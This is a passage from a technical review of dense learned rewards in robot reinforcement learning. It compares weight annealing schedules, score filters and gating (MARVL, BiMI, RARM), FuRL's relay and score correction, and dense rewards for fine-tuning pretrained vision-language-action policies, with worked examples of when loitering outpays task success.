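The figure for LIV is the average calculated from its separate results on the easy and hard tasks, because the printed mean of 39% does not match them. The uncertainties are around 10 points, so the order in the middle of the table could change, but the range from 16% to 72% is too wide to be due to chance. At identical settings, one score sped up learning considerably and another nearly prevented it. A lower weight might have improved the results for Voltron and R3M somewhat, but if their scores contained nothing useful, it would at best have brought them close to the 41% achieved with the success reward alone.

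The same model can also produce different scores. LIV lowered mean success in FuRL's experiment but seems to have raised it here, after fine-tuning on Meta-World videos and normalization. The wording of the instruction can matter too. When Fu and colleagues replaced "Open a drawer" with "Grab the white handle and open the green drawer", the robot learned faster. With the meaningless instruction "None", it usually did poorly. Each instruction produces a different score, which may need a different weight.

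The same weight can affect tasks differently even when the score, its scale and the algorithm stay the same. At a weight of 0.05, the LIV score coincided with one more successful run on reaching and two fewer on opening a window. With $\lambda = 50$, VLMeg did well on the faucet and badly on the plate. How easily the robot finds its first success and whether the score peaks near that success depend on the task, and rescaling the reward changes neither. A designer who reuses a weight on a new task should at least rerun the success-only control and test the converted weight, a third of it and three times it.

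## Reducing the dense term during training

A robot may need different weights on the learned reward at different stages of training. Before the first success, a larger weight makes the learned reward easier to distinguish from errors in the value estimates. Once the robot can finish the task, the same weight may be large enough that it earns more by collecting the learned reward than by finishing. Annealing is meant to suit both stages by starting with a larger weight and reducing it during training.

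### Schedules and their timing

The simplest schedules depend only on the number of training steps $n$. A linear schedule reduces the weight by the same amount at every step and reaches zero after $N$ steps. An exponential schedule halves the weight every $H$ steps and never quite reaches zero:

$$w_n = w_0\max\!\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{n}{N}\right) \qquad\text{or}\qquad w_n = w_0\,2^{-n/H}$$

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AtomicRL*, use a more flexible linear schedule to fine-tune vision-language-action policies on tasks with several stages:

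$$w_n = w_0\left[1 - (1-f)\,\mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{n-n_1}{n_2-n_1},\,0,\,1\right)\right]$$

The clip function limits the fraction to between 0 and 1, so the weight stays at $w_0$ until $n_1$, falls linearly to $fw_0$ at $n_2$, and then remains constant.

A success-triggered schedule depends on how well the robot is doing. If $\bar s_n$ is a moving average of the recent success rate, one version is

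$$w_n = w_{\min} + (w_{\max} - w_{\min})(1 - \bar s_n)$$

In the cup example, the initial weight of 0.05 is six times the break-even weight of 0.0083. A linear decay to zero over 500,000 steps reaches the break-even weight five sixths of the way through, after about 417,000 steps. An exponential decay with a half-life of 100,000 steps reaches it after $\log_2 6 \approx 2.58$ half-lives, or about 258,000 steps.

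| Training step | Linear weight | Exponential weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 100,000 | 0.040 | 0.025 |
| 200,000 | 0.030 | 0.0125 |
| 258,000 | 0.024 | 0.0083 |
| 417,000 | 0.0083 | 0.0028 |
| 500,000 | 0 | 0.0016 |

With 200 steps per episode, holding the cup in the air earns more than putting it down for about 2,080 episodes under the linear schedule, or 1,290 under the exponential one. By then the robot may have learned the useful skill of picking up the cup and carrying it to the saucer, but also the unhelpful habit of holding it there very steadily.

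As shown earlier, the break-even weight also falls as the robot gets faster. At training step 200,000, the linear schedule's weight of 0.03 makes loitering more rewarding than finishing for any robot that could finish before about step 158 of the episode. The exponential schedule's weight of 0.0125 does so only for a robot that could finish before step 100. A schedule therefore has to reduce the weight faster than the break-even weight falls.

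The success-triggered formula can lower the weight too late. With $w_{\max} = 0.05$ and $w_{\min} = 0$, the weight falls to the break-even value of 0.0083 only when the robot succeeds in 83% of episodes. Until then, loitering earns more than finishing the task, which can keep the success rate from ever getting that high. Lowering the weight at the first signs of success is safer. For instance, $w_n = w_0\max(0,\ 1 - \bar s_n/0.2)$ reaches break-even at a success rate of 17%.

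### Fading too early and fading too late

If the weight reaches zero before the first success, the only task reward left is one the robot has never received. All failed attempts then have the same return, so the reward no longer reinforces what the robot learned from the dense score. SAC's bonus for acting randomly remains and can gradually undo a good approach to the cup. An exponential schedule leads to the same result more slowly, because it halves the differences in return between failed attempts every 100,000 steps. After a million steps, they are about a thousandth of their initial size, too small to show up in an imprecise value estimate.

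If the weight fades too late, the robot has already settled into loitering. Once the weight falls below break-even, finishing the task earns more than loitering, but the robot can learn this only from episodes in which it finishes. In the linear example, about 417 episodes remain after that point before the schedule ends. A robot that still puts the cup down by accident in 1% of episodes has a better than 98% chance of succeeding at least once in that time. If training has made it so steady that this happens in only 0.01% of episodes, the chance is about 4%. If it hasn't succeeded by the time the weight reaches zero, it has no reward signal, just as when the weight fades too early, and it also explores less.

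Reducing the dense reward's weight too early looks different in the logs from reducing it too late. If the reduction comes too early, the success rate stays at zero and the dense score falls with the weight. If it comes too late, the dense score stays high and flat while the success rate is near zero. A sensible precaution is to hold the weight constant until the robot has succeeded a few dozen times, and then start reducing it. Changing the schedule won't help if the robot never achieves those successes.

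### Replay buffers and lagging value estimates

Algorithms such as SAC keep past steps in a replay buffer and train on them repeatedly. If the program stores only the sum of the two rewards, each old step keeps the weight that applied when the robot took it. Under the exponential schedule, the weights in the buffer average 0.014 at step 500,000, although the current weight is 0.0016. The average falls to the break-even weight only at about step 860,000, which is 600,000 steps later than planned.

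The program should therefore store the success reward and the learned score separately and compute the sum each time it draws a step from the buffer:

$$r = r_{\text{task}} + w_{\text{now}}\, r_{\text{learned}}$$

This also makes early successes more useful. A success from step 50,000, when loitering still earned more than succeeding, becomes an example of the best available behaviour once the dense term's weight has fallen. PPO doesn't have this problem because it trains only on newly collected episodes.

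Correct rewards in the buffer do not immediately correct the value network, which estimates future return and learned its estimates under larger weights. SAC computes its training targets with a slowly updated copy of this network, which commonly moves a fraction $\eta = 0.005$ of the way towards the current network at each update. If the current network fits its targets perfectly, the error in the value of a loitering state shrinks with a time constant of

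$$\frac{1}{\eta(1-\gamma)} = \frac{1}{0.005 \times 0.01} = 20{,}000 \text{ updates}$$

at $\gamma = 0.99$. With one update per step, the value estimate trails a slow schedule by roughly 20,000 steps, which hardly matters when the weight takes hundreds of thousands of steps to fall. It matters more after a sudden switch. At a weight of 0.05, holding the cup at a score of 0.8 indefinitely is worth $0.05 \times 0.8/0.01 = 4$, while putting it down is worth 1. If the designer sets the weight to zero at once, the estimate for holding still takes about 28,000 updates to fall below 1. A drop in success right after a switch is therefore no reason to abandon it.

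A second value network avoids this lag. Because a return is a sum, the value of an action $a$ in state $s$ splits into two parts:

$$Q(s,a) = Q_{\text{task}}(s,a) + w\,Q_{\text{learned}}(s,a)$$

One network learns from the success reward and the other from the unweighted score, both for the current policy. When $w$ changes, the total changes immediately. The networks must still adapt to changes in the policy, but the scale of their targets no longer depends on the schedule. The designer can also see which reward makes an action attractive. For example, if $Q_{\text{task}}$ is the same everywhere, the robot is following only the learned score.

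Training a separate value network for each reward takes more computation and adds a second source of error. SAC usually trains two copies of its value network and uses the lower estimate to avoid overestimating value. With separate rewards, it should use the lower of the two weighted totals, because taking the lower estimate for each reward separately would make the total too low. A single network for the combined reward is probably enough when the weight follows a slow, fixed schedule, but separate networks are more attractive when the weight changes suddenly or can rise again. This argument is based on the arithmetic above, not on an experiment.

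### Switching the dense reward off

Some methods skip the gradual decay and remove the dense reward all at once. One is Dense2Sparse, from *Balance Between Efficient and Effective Learning* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2020). It trained a simulated arm on a dense reward alone for a preset number of episodes, then on a sparse reward alone. A neural network estimated the distance from the gripper to a block from a single camera, with an average error of about 1.4 cm. The dense reward was based on this estimate, which the policy also received as input.

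Luo, Dong and colleagues compared a sparse reward, a dense reward, and a switch from dense to sparse during training. On a reaching task, the final success rate was 95% with the sparse reward and 100% with either the dense reward or the switch. They then turned the camera by 5 and 10 degrees without retraining the network that estimated the block's position. Success with the sparse reward fell to 50% and 33%, while the switched policies stayed at 100%. On a lifting task, the success rate was 60% with the sparse reward, 65% with the dense reward and 99% with the switch. Each result is an average over three training runs.

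They attribute the gain to the sparse reward having no estimation errors, but the size of the rewards may also have contributed. During the dense phase of the lifting task, a gripper centred 1 cm from the middle of the block received about 0.90 per step without grasping it, and grasping raised this only to 1. After the switch, the robot received nothing until it touched the block, then 1 for touching it, 1.25 for grasping it and 2.25 for lifting it. The switch thus removed the reward for staying near the block without touching it. The robot was still rewarded at each stage of the lift, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if only the finished lift were rewarded.

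The learned score can also be dropped earlier, at the end of pretraining, before the robot is given a specific task. Adeniji and colleagues did this in simulation with R3M, a model trained on videos of people that scores how well the change since the first frame matches an instruction. The robot received a different instruction in each episode. Its reward was 10% R3M score and 90% novelty bonus, which it earned by reaching states where a set of prediction models disagreed about what would happen next. They then dropped the R3M score and trained the robot on the actual task with a handwritten reward.

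Across the manipulation tasks, the pretrained robots consistently outperformed robots trained from scratch, and did as well as or better than robots pretrained on novelty alone. On a cup-lifting task, pretraining on the language score alone worked about as well with snippets of Shakespeare as with relevant instructions. Shakespeare did much worse than relevant instructions only when the language score was combined with the novelty bonus. Because the handwritten reward in the second phase was dense, the experiment does not test whether pretraining can get a robot to its first success under a sparse reward.

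Adeniji and colleagues kept the policy after pretraining but retrained only a linear part of the value network, for stability. In *Generalizable Dense Reward for Long-Horizon Robotic Tasks*, Yong, Sheng and colleagues (2026) instead start with a policy trained on demonstrations and use the learned score, a vision-language model's progress estimates, to train the value network it lacks. After 200,000 steps, they drop the progress reward. For the rest of training, up to 50 million steps in total, the robot receives a reward of 10 for success and a small reward for self-certainty, a measure of how strongly the policy favours some actions over others.

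The switch came so early partly because querying a large vision-language model at every step would have been too slow. In simulation, the initialization improved results even without the self-certainty reward. Success at fetching objects rose from 65.2% with the success reward alone to 68.0%, and success at finding objects by their use, such as something to sit on, rose from 79.7% to 89.0%. The robot also took more direct routes. The success-only figures match those of FLaRe, an earlier method whose training settings Yong and colleagues followed, so the compared results may come from separate sets of runs. They also didn't test keeping the progress reward constant throughout training, so it is unclear whether switching it off improved success or only saved computation.

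Experience gradually overwrites these early estimates, as it does the initial Q-values in Wiewiora's result. A false positive in the progress model can therefore mislead the robot for a while, but it can't keep rewarding the robot for loitering.

### The relay in FuRL

The relay of Fu and colleagues deals with premature loitering while keeping the weight at 0.05. It alternates between a mixed-reward policy and a success-only policy. At the start of each episode, the program picks how many steps to run before the policies switch, and they keep alternating until the episode ends. All the data go into a shared replay buffer, and each policy learns from it with its own reward, so the two rewards must be available separately.

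Switching control between the two policies helps both. The success-only policy gets no dense reward for staying in a high-scoring state, so it can move the gripper out of a bad pose. The mixed-reward policy can bring the gripper near the object, where the success-only policy then explores. Both policies can use a success found by either one.

The relay ends once the buffer holds 2,500 samples from successful episodes, which is ten successes if each episode lasts 250 steps. From then on, the mixed-reward policy collects all the data, and Fu and colleagues evaluate this policy. Adding the relay to the plain sum nearly doubled mean success. Removing it from the full method made the robot fail completely on some tasks, including pressing a button and opening a door, because the method could no longer collect the successes it needed to correct the score.

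The stopping rule makes sense if the remaining problem was finding the first success. It is riskier if the weight is above break-even, because the policy that stays in control then has a reason to loiter instead of finishing the task. A designer could combine the two ideas by starting to reduce $w$ when the relay ends.

### Letting performance set the weight

Chowdhury, Mazumder and colleagues (2025), in *LaGEA*, adapt the weight automatically. After each episode, a small vision-language model describes what went wrong. The method turns this description and the instruction into a score for each step, based on whether the robot has moved closer to the goal and to what the feedback describes. The weight follows the success-triggered formula above, with one change. In place of the success rate, it uses

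$$P = \max\!\left(\bar s,\ q^2\right)$$

where $q$ is the share of steps in a training batch at which the learned score for approaching the goal rose. If the score rises at 90% of steps, $P$ is at least 0.81 and the weight is close to its minimum, even if the robot has never succeeded. This weakens a misleading score once the robot has learned to climb it, but it can also remove useful guidance before the first success. With pure noise, $q$ would be about 0.5, so the weight would start a quarter of the way down its range.

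The method adds the learned score only at steps without success. The task reward at those steps is −1 and the weighted score always has a magnitude below 1, so their total reward stays negative, while success earns 1. The robot therefore has no incentive to loiter at any point in the schedule, and the decay mainly serves to reduce noise. Average success was higher than with the best earlier methods by 9.0% on Meta-World tasks with random goals, 5.3% on those with fixed goals, and 17% on Fetch tasks. These gains come from the whole method, including the written feedback, so the schedule's contribution cannot be determined from them.

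Zhao, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *EaDex*, use a more cautious trigger for training pairs of simulated robot hands to open objects such as a box or a waffle iron. The decaying terms reward the robot for imitating human hand movements recorded with a depth camera. Each reduction multiplies their weights by a constant below 1, down to a fixed minimum, and happens only if four conditions hold:

- training has lasted for a minimum time;
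- enough time has passed since the last reduction;
- the average reward for touching the object in the right way is above a threshold;
- episodes last long enough on average.

The waiting period between reductions gives the value network time to adjust to the new weight. Using contact as the trigger lets the weight fall before the first success, which avoids the trap described earlier. For a learned visual score, the designer would need a measure of contact from the simulator or a sensor, since a trigger based on the score itself would share its errors. Contact is also weaker evidence than success, because a robot can hold a lid correctly without opening it.

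*Self-Correcting VLA* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) derives the dense reward from the policy's own predictions. A pretrained policy predicts where the gripper should move next, and a second, smaller policy learns corrections to its actions. The dense reward depends on the cosine of the angle between the predicted and actual movement, and on the pretrained policy's estimate of task progress. This needs no separate reward model, but it rewards agreement with the pretrained policy even where that policy's prediction needs correcting.

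The "reward decay" in *Z-1*, which discounts late successes, is something different, because it involves no dense reward whose weight could fall during training.

### Fixed and decaying weights compared

Two studies from 2026 compare a fixed weight with a decaying one under matched conditions, but only *AtomicRL* does so for a progress score learned from images and added to a sparse success reward. Across ten tasks with 50 trials each, the robot succeeded in 89.0% of trials with a fixed weight, 89.6% with linear annealing, and 87.8% with no progress reward. The difference between the fixed and annealed weights is 3 successes in 500 trials, well within chance.

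The form of the reward may explain why annealing mattered so little. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues reward discounted changes in progress, as in potential-based shaping, but add no dense reward on the last step of an episode. Over the episode, these rewards reduce to a reward for the progress reached by the end. Standing still cannot increase that progress, so a fixed weight gives the robot no reason to loiter. They annealed the weight because they were concerned that a permanent dense reward would dilute the success signal, a milder problem than loitering. *Event2Reward* (2026) also uses the potential-based form, sets the potential of terminal states to zero, and keeps a weight of 1 by default.

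The larger gain comes from *EaDex*. With the same demonstrations, training budget and PPO settings, mean success over nine hand-object combinations was 23.5% with fixed imitation weights and 36.5% with decaying ones, with three seeds each. That is good evidence that imitating imprecise recordings helps early in training but hinders learning later. However, the decaying reward was not a visual score of task completion, and the task reward was itself dense, so the robot still had guidance after the imitation terms faded. Zhao and colleagues also report large gains on higher-quality recordings, but they took the fixed-weight results for that comparison from an earlier paper.

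Neither study tests the riskiest arrangement, in which a robot receives a raw progress or similarity score at every step on top of a sparse success reward. A fair test would also need a smaller constant weight as a control. In *EaDex*, the fixed weights stayed at their initial values, so the decaying weights were lower on average, and a smaller constant weight might have produced part of the gain. For the cup, the test would compare the decay from 0.05 with a constant 0.05 and with a constant weight below 0.0083. If the smaller constant weight does as well as the decay, the schedule only adds settings to tune.

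## Filtering the dense term instead of shrinking it everywhere

A weight multiplies every score by the same number, whether the score is right or wrong. Suppose a progress model gives 0.8 both to a gripper that has hold of a drawer handle and to one that hovers beside it. At $w = 0.05$ each position earns 0.04 per step, and at $w = 0.005$ each earns 0.004. Annealing reduces both amounts over time but never separates them. A filter lets the weight vary with the situation:

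$$r_t = r_{\text{task},t} + w\,g_t\,r_{\text{learned},t}$$

Here $g_t$ is close to 1 where the designer has reason to trust the score and close to 0 elsewhere. If $g_t$ is constant, the reward is the ordinary weighted sum with a smaller weight on the dense term, so how well a filter works depends on the information used to set $g_t$.

### Thresholding small scores

The easiest information to get is the size of the score itself. As noted earlier, a similarity score gives small positive amounts to almost any picture of a robot arm, and a robot can accumulate them without making progress. In MARVL, Zhou and colleagues remove these amounts in three steps:

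1. They collect the similarity scores from the first 10,000 training steps, when the robot moves at random.
2. They set a threshold $\theta$ at the 97th percentile of these scores, so only 3% of the scores from random movement exceed it.
3. They replace each score $c$ with $\sigma(\kappa(c-\theta))$, where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1 and the steepness $\kappa$ is 100.

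This example uses invented scores, a threshold of 0.24, and the published weight of 0.05 and discount factor of 0.99. A robot that receives the same score at every step indefinitely has a return of $0.05/(1-0.99) = 5$ times that score.

| Behaviour | Similarity | Return without filter | Filtered score | Return with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving aimlessly | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.018 | 0.09 |
| Staying at the threshold | 0.24 | 1.20 | 0.500 | 2.50 |
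| Hovering over the button | 0.28 | 1.40 | 0.982 | 4.91 |

Without the filter, moving aimlessly is worth as much as a success bonus of 1 received immediately. The filter cuts this to 0.09, but it also makes hovering over the button 3.5 times as valuable. For a robot that could press the button at once, the weight above which waiting earns more than pressing falls from about 0.036 to 0.010. A designer who adds a filter therefore has to recalculate this weight or subtract a penalty at each step, as FuRL does.

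Zhou and colleagues tested the filter by training with the unfiltered scores on two Meta-World tasks. Without the filter, the robot learned to open a door more slowly, and its success rate at pressing a button collapsed during training. On the button task, the unfiltered score gave spurious rewards early in a correct execution. As in MARVL's comparison with other methods, some of the benefit could come from the stronger signal that the curve produces. A control with the raw score multiplied by a constant would help separate the effect of filtering from that of a stronger signal.

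They also compared the threshold with two other noise filters, an exponential moving average and a Kalman filter. The moving average blends each new score with the previous average. Their version adds hysteresis, so the reward switches on at a higher level than it switches off. The Kalman filter predicts the next score and then corrects the prediction with the new measurement, based on how noisy each is assumed to be. The robot eventually learned with all three methods, but the threshold was the simplest and the most consistent. The moving average responded late to sudden progress on some tasks, and the Kalman filter was sensitive to its settings and gave less consistent results across tasks.

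A threshold cannot change which of two images scores higher, because the S-shaped curve always rises. If a stuck gripper scores higher than a successful one before filtering, it still does afterwards. Filtering can change which of two episodes earns more, though, because many small scores no longer add up to a large total.

### Whether false positives do more harm than false negatives

The right threshold depends on which errors do more harm. Raising it lets fewer false positives through but produces more false negatives, which are low scores for behaviour that accomplishes all or part of the task. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) argues that false positives are worse.

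Their theoretical argument treats the learned reward as an estimate of future success. If the estimate for some state is too high, the policy keeps returning to it and collects more unearned reward, so the error can grow. If the estimate is too low, the policy loses guidance there but has no incentive to go somewhere worse. They derive an upper bound on the harm when the estimate is never too high, and find no comparable bound when it can be too high. This does not prove that every overestimate is worse than every underestimate.

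They tested this directly in *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game where the player must find a key and leave through a door. They wrote reward models that read the player's position from the game, so they could add errors deliberately. All agents in the table also received a novelty bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. The last column measures both how fast and how well the agents learned.

| Subgoal rewards | Success rate | Area under the reward curve |
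|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.550 |
| Correct | 100% | 0.608 |
| Small rewards for coming near a subgoal | 73.3% | 0.183 |
| Rewards for subgoals in any order | 16.7% | 0.051 |

In the last case, agents kept heading for the door, which was the final subgoal, without the key. The first row amounts to a model that misses every subgoal, and it did far better than either model with false positives. But the novelty bonus alone was enough to solve this task. Without it, agents never succeeded with no subgoal rewards and always succeeded with correct ones. False negatives did little harm only because the agent had another way to find its first success, which a robot that depends on the dense term does not have.

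In a second experiment, Huang and colleagues either removed the reward from some percentage of the correct locations (false negatives) or added a one-time reward of 0.1 at locations covering the same percentage of the map (false positives). The false positives did more damage, but the comparison is biased towards their hypothesis. Most of a map is not a subgoal, so the same percentage produces many more false positives than false negatives.

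Good validation results did not prevent the problem. In *Crafter*, a two-dimensional survival game, about 98% of one reward model's positive judgements were correct on validation data. Agents trained with it scored 9.4, compared with 16.8 for agents trained without a learned reward. False positives can become much more common once a policy reaches situations that the validation data doesn't cover. The experiment's fixed list of instructions also made the game harder, so the reward model may not account for the whole difference.

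### A one-time reward

The remedy that Huang and colleagues propose is called BiMI. It rewards each instruction once, when the similarity $c$ reaches a threshold $q$, and reduces the reward if the signal has been firing often:

$$r_{\text{BiMI}} = \max\big(\mathbf{1}[c \ge q] - f,\ 0\big)$$

The first term is 1 if the score passes and 0 otherwise, and $f$ is the share of steps at which the signal fired in the previous round of training. A signal that fired on 30% of steps is worth 0.7.

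BiMI sets its threshold from examples of correct behaviour, aiming to accept at least 90% of them. This limits false negatives, whereas MARVL's threshold limits how often random movement earns a reward. BiMI's published pseudocode takes the 90th percentile of the correct examples' scores, which would accept only about 10% of them. Using the 10th percentile instead would match the stated aim.

The table shows results for one of the two reward models tested, a version of PixL2R. The scores combine success rates on many subtasks and can't be compared between games. Minigrid is a grid world in which the agent has to visit objects in a given order.

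| Reward | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity score | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| One-time reward | 0.137 | 31.2 | 10.7 |
| BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| BiMI and novelty bonus | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |
| Novelty bonus alone | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |

BiMI made the learned reward less harmful, but not always worth using. Adding BiMI to the novelty bonus clearly helped in *Montezuma's Revenge*, made little difference in Minigrid and nearly halved the score in Crafter. In Crafter, the frequency term also penalized actions that the player must repeat to survive, such as drinking water.

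None of these environments involves robot manipulation, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their very sparse tasks may exaggerate the effect of false positives. The frequency term could cause trouble on a robot too. If a drawer stays open for the last 60% of an episode and the signal fires throughout, the reward for opening it will be only 0.4 in the next round. The one-time reward is easier to transfer because it removes the incentive to stay in a state that has already been rewarded.

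### Gating progress by confidence

*RARM* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to robot manipulation, using information that a single threshold lacks. It needs one video of a successful execution, which it cuts into overlapping five-frame clips. Each clip gets a progress value from 0 to 1 based on its position in the video. During training, a comparison model finds the clip that best matches the robot's recent movement. The model was trained on ordinary videos of people, animals and vehicles, with no robot data.

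The match counts only if it passes a confidence gate. If clip $j$ is the best match, with score $g$ and progress $\pi_j$, the progress estimate is

$$p_t = \begin{cases} \pi_j & \text{if } g \ge \delta_j \text{ and } \pi_j > p_{t-1} \\ p_{t-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The robot receives a reward of 1 when $p_t$ rises and 0 otherwise. Holding still, repeating a movement and making an uncertain match all earn nothing.

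Each clip has its own threshold $\delta_j$, because everything scores high against clips that show a distinctive movement and low against slow or uneventful ones. Yang and colleagues compare the demonstration with itself, take the highest score that each clip receives, and subtract 0.5. If this gives a threshold of 2.5 for a distinctive grasp and 0.7 for a slow approach, an unrelated movement that scores 1.8 against the grasp fails, and a correct approach that scores 1.1 passes. No common threshold could accept the approach and reject the unrelated movement. Separate thresholds therefore let the gate correct an ordering that MARVL's curve has to preserve.

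Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, that a robot cannot learn from a success signal whether it is advancing, standing still or undoing its work. RARM's reward separates the first case from the other two, but it doesn't penalize undoing. Yang and colleagues left out this penalty because failures in their experiments tended to show up as a loss of confident matches rather than as reliable backward progress. A robot that drops an object therefore gets no further dense reward, even for picking it up again, until it passes its previous best progress.

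If a confident but false match makes the estimate jump from 0.2 to 0.9, the robot receives a single reward of 1 and loses the rewards it could have earned in between. It therefore gains little from the mistake, but it has almost no guidance for the rest of the episode.

In simulation, Yang and colleagues trained policies from scratch on four Meta-World and five LIBERO tasks, with five seeds each. They combined each dense reward with a success reward of 5 and a penalty of 0.5 per step. RARM performed best overall, ahead of Robometer, four other published methods, and a version that used the raw similarity to the demonstration. They also tested the gate on one task from each benchmark. Removing it lowered performance, and so did making it so strict that the progress estimate rarely changed. The drop with the overly strict gate is evidence from manipulation that false negatives matter too.

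In cloth folding, the gate reduced the reward RARM gave a failed execution from 1.89 times that of a successful one to half. Reward was measured by counting how often each model's progress estimate reached a new maximum. The failed execution received 0.88 times as much reward as the successful one with Robometer, and RARM without the gate did worse than any of the other models. This comparison used a single pair of executions, so the exact ratios mean little.

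On a real two-armed robot, they used the rewards to adapt a pretrained policy. After 90 training episodes, the robot passed an object from one arm to the other in 23 of 30 trials with RARM, 14 with a success reward alone and 5 with Robometer. For folding clothes, the counts were 25, 7 and 9. On the hand-over task, where the robot could already succeed occasionally, an unreliable dense reward did worse than no dense reward.

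The gate depends on the demonstration, so a valid solution that looks different may not be matched confidently and may earn no dense reward. Tasks with repeated movements are also difficult, because the same view can belong to several stages. Small differences in contact or grip may not be visible to the camera.

### Correcting the score with real successes

A robot's own successes can show where the score is wrong. In FuRL, Fu and colleagues leave the large image-text model unchanged and add two small trainable networks, one after the image vector and one after the text vector. The learned reward is the cosine similarity between their outputs. The networks learn from a ranking loss on pairs of images:

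$$\ell(a,b) = \max\big(0,\ c(b) - c(a) + \delta\big)$$

Here $a$ is the image that should score higher, $c$ is the learned score and $\delta$ is a margin of 0.1. If a successful image scores 0.22 and a failed one scores 0.25, the loss is 0.13. The loss reaches zero once the successful image scores at least 0.1 higher than the failed one.

After the robot's first success, training uses two kinds of image pairs. In the first, it ranks an image from a successful episode above one from a failed episode. In the second, it takes two images ten steps apart in the same successful episode and ranks the later one higher. If the gripper often gets stuck in a corner during failures and never goes there during successes, the first kind of pair lowers that corner's score. The second kind makes the score rise along a path that is known to work.

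The labels are imprecise because they apply to whole episodes. If an episode fails because the object slips after a good grasp, the loss lowers the score of the grasp too. Opening images look much the same in successes and failures, so the loss cannot separate them. Some of these conflicts should average out with more episodes, because a useful grasp will also appear in many successes.

Before the first success, neither kind of pair exists, so Fu and colleagues rank pairs of failed images by how close each is to a goal image. This ranking depends on the same image model whose errors they want to correct, so it is a weaker source of information. The relay described earlier makes a first success more likely.

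In the ablation, with 50 runs per method, correcting the score after the first success raised the relay's success rate from 54% (27 runs) to 70% (35 runs), and adding the goal image raised it to 76% (38 runs). The three extra successes with the goal image came from pushing a puck and pressing a button, and are too few on their own to show that the image helps. In separate tests, removing either stage of the correction made learning slower or less consistent.

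Huang and colleagues object that fine-tuning a large model during reinforcement learning takes too much computation to be practical. FuRL avoids most of this computation by training only the two small networks. It can store the large model's output for each image and use it to recompute the score whenever the small networks change.

Successful episodes cannot supply information that is missing from the image. When the goal moved between episodes, FuRL's success rate at pushing fell from 80% to 6%. The robot had learned to push the puck without grasping it, which worked poorly over longer distances. The arm also sometimes blocked the camera's view of the puck or the goal.

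### Confident errors pass the filter

A filter based on confidence removes errors only if the model is less confident when it is wrong. MARVL's threshold admits 3% of the scores from random movement, but training can make the states that produce those scores far more common. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that false success signals can remain and recommend human checks for use on real robots.

Robometer often scores wrong-object failures as high as successes. In the drawer study with the second starting policy, Luo and colleagues found that a wrong-object failure scored higher than a success in about 63% of random pairs. Raising a threshold on that score would therefore tend to remove successes before these failures.

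A steep threshold can even make such an error worse. If every execution in the first drawer study received the average score for its outcome, a steep threshold at 0.5 would raise the scores of both successes and wrong-object failures to nearly 1 and lower those of other failures to nearly 0. By the earlier first-order calculation, the success bonus needed to stop wrong-object failures from increasing would rise from 1.7 to about 4 per unit of dense reward. The four-step check should therefore use the filtered score that the robot will receive in training.

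FuRL's correction can lower a high score given to the wrong behavior, provided that the success signal is correct and the behavior appears among the failures. If a faulty detector labels opening the wrong drawer as a success, the ranking loss will raise that behavior's score further.

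## Adding dense rewards when fine-tuning pretrained robot policies

A pretrained policy often completes the task in some of its attempts before reinforcement learning begins. The success reward therefore separates good attempts from bad ones from the start, and the dense reward is not needed to lead the robot to its first success. The dense reward can still speed up learning, but its errors can make a working policy worse.

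How much the success reward can teach depends on the success rate $p$. Suppose the algorithm compares $n$ attempts at the same task. The success reward distinguishes between them only if at least one succeeds and at least one fails, which happens with probability

$$1 - p^n - (1-p)^n$$

The chance that a group of eight attempts includes both successes and failures is 8% at a success rate of 1%, 83% at 20% and 99% at 50%. It falls to 34% at a success rate of 95%, when most groups contain no failure. A dense term can therefore add the most when successes are rare.

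Results from Yin and colleagues fit this pattern. They fine-tuned GR00T-N1.5, a pretrained vision-language-action policy, on 16 simulated kitchen tasks from the RoboCasa365 benchmark. Some policies received a reward only for completing the task, and others also received rewards for subtasks that the simulator confirmed. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over three evaluations.

| Task length in steps | Before reinforcement learning | Success reward only | Success and subtask rewards |
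|---|---|---|---|
| 800–1,000 | 52.6 | 59.8 | 63.3 |
| 1,000–1,400 | 48.3 | 54.3 | 61.0 |
| 1,400–2,900 | 26.6 | 27.8 | 36.5 |

On the longest tasks, the success reward alone added about one point, which is within the margin of error. Adding the subtask rewards brought the total gain to ten points. With a different pretrained policy, π0.5, the success reward alone made no measurable difference to the average over all 16 tasks, while the subtask rewards raised it from 40.4% to 44.8%.

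When a task is short, a pretrained policy that rarely succeeds can still improve without a dense reward. Lee and colleagues trained a real robot arm on two tasks that its pretrained policy completed in 5% and 10% of trials. The only reward was a person's score of 1 for each success and 0 for each failure. After 6,000 steps, the success rates were 75% and 90%. Training began with 20 attempts by the pretrained policy. At a success rate of 5%, 20 attempts have a 64% chance of including at least one success.

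The training method probably also helped. Lee and colleagues used DSRL, which leaves the pretrained policy unchanged and trains a second, smaller policy to choose the random noise that the pretrained policy turns into actions. The robot therefore tries only behaviours that the pretrained policy can already produce. Episodes lasted at most 70 steps.

### Dense scores on top of a true success reward

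In simulation, Fang and colleagues first trained π0, another vision-language-action policy, on LIBERO demonstrations, then continued training it with PPO, using either the simulator's success reward alone or that reward plus their progress score. They tested each checkpoint in 500 trials, 50 per task, and describe the results with the dense score as "competitive or improved performance". This wording suggests that the score helped in some comparisons and made no clear difference in others.

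The conditions favoured the dense score. The progress model had trained on LIBERO demonstrations, and its estimates on test episodes from that benchmark were off by an average of only 0.044 on a scale from 0 to 1. The weight also kept the total dense reward no larger than the success bonus. A less accurate score would probably help less.

On a real Franka arm, Fang and colleagues used DSRL to train π0 to stack cups and to put a ball in a basket. The baseline reward was a penalty of 1 for every step until the task was complete, so training included a success signal both with and without the dense score. They do not state whether a person or a model decided when the task was complete. Adding the dense score raised success from 60% to 80% on the cups and from 40% to 70% on the ball. Each result comes from ten trials, so the two tasks together had 15 successes out of 20 with the dense score and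 10 out of 20 without it. If the dense score had no effect, a difference at least this large in its favour would occur about one time in ten.

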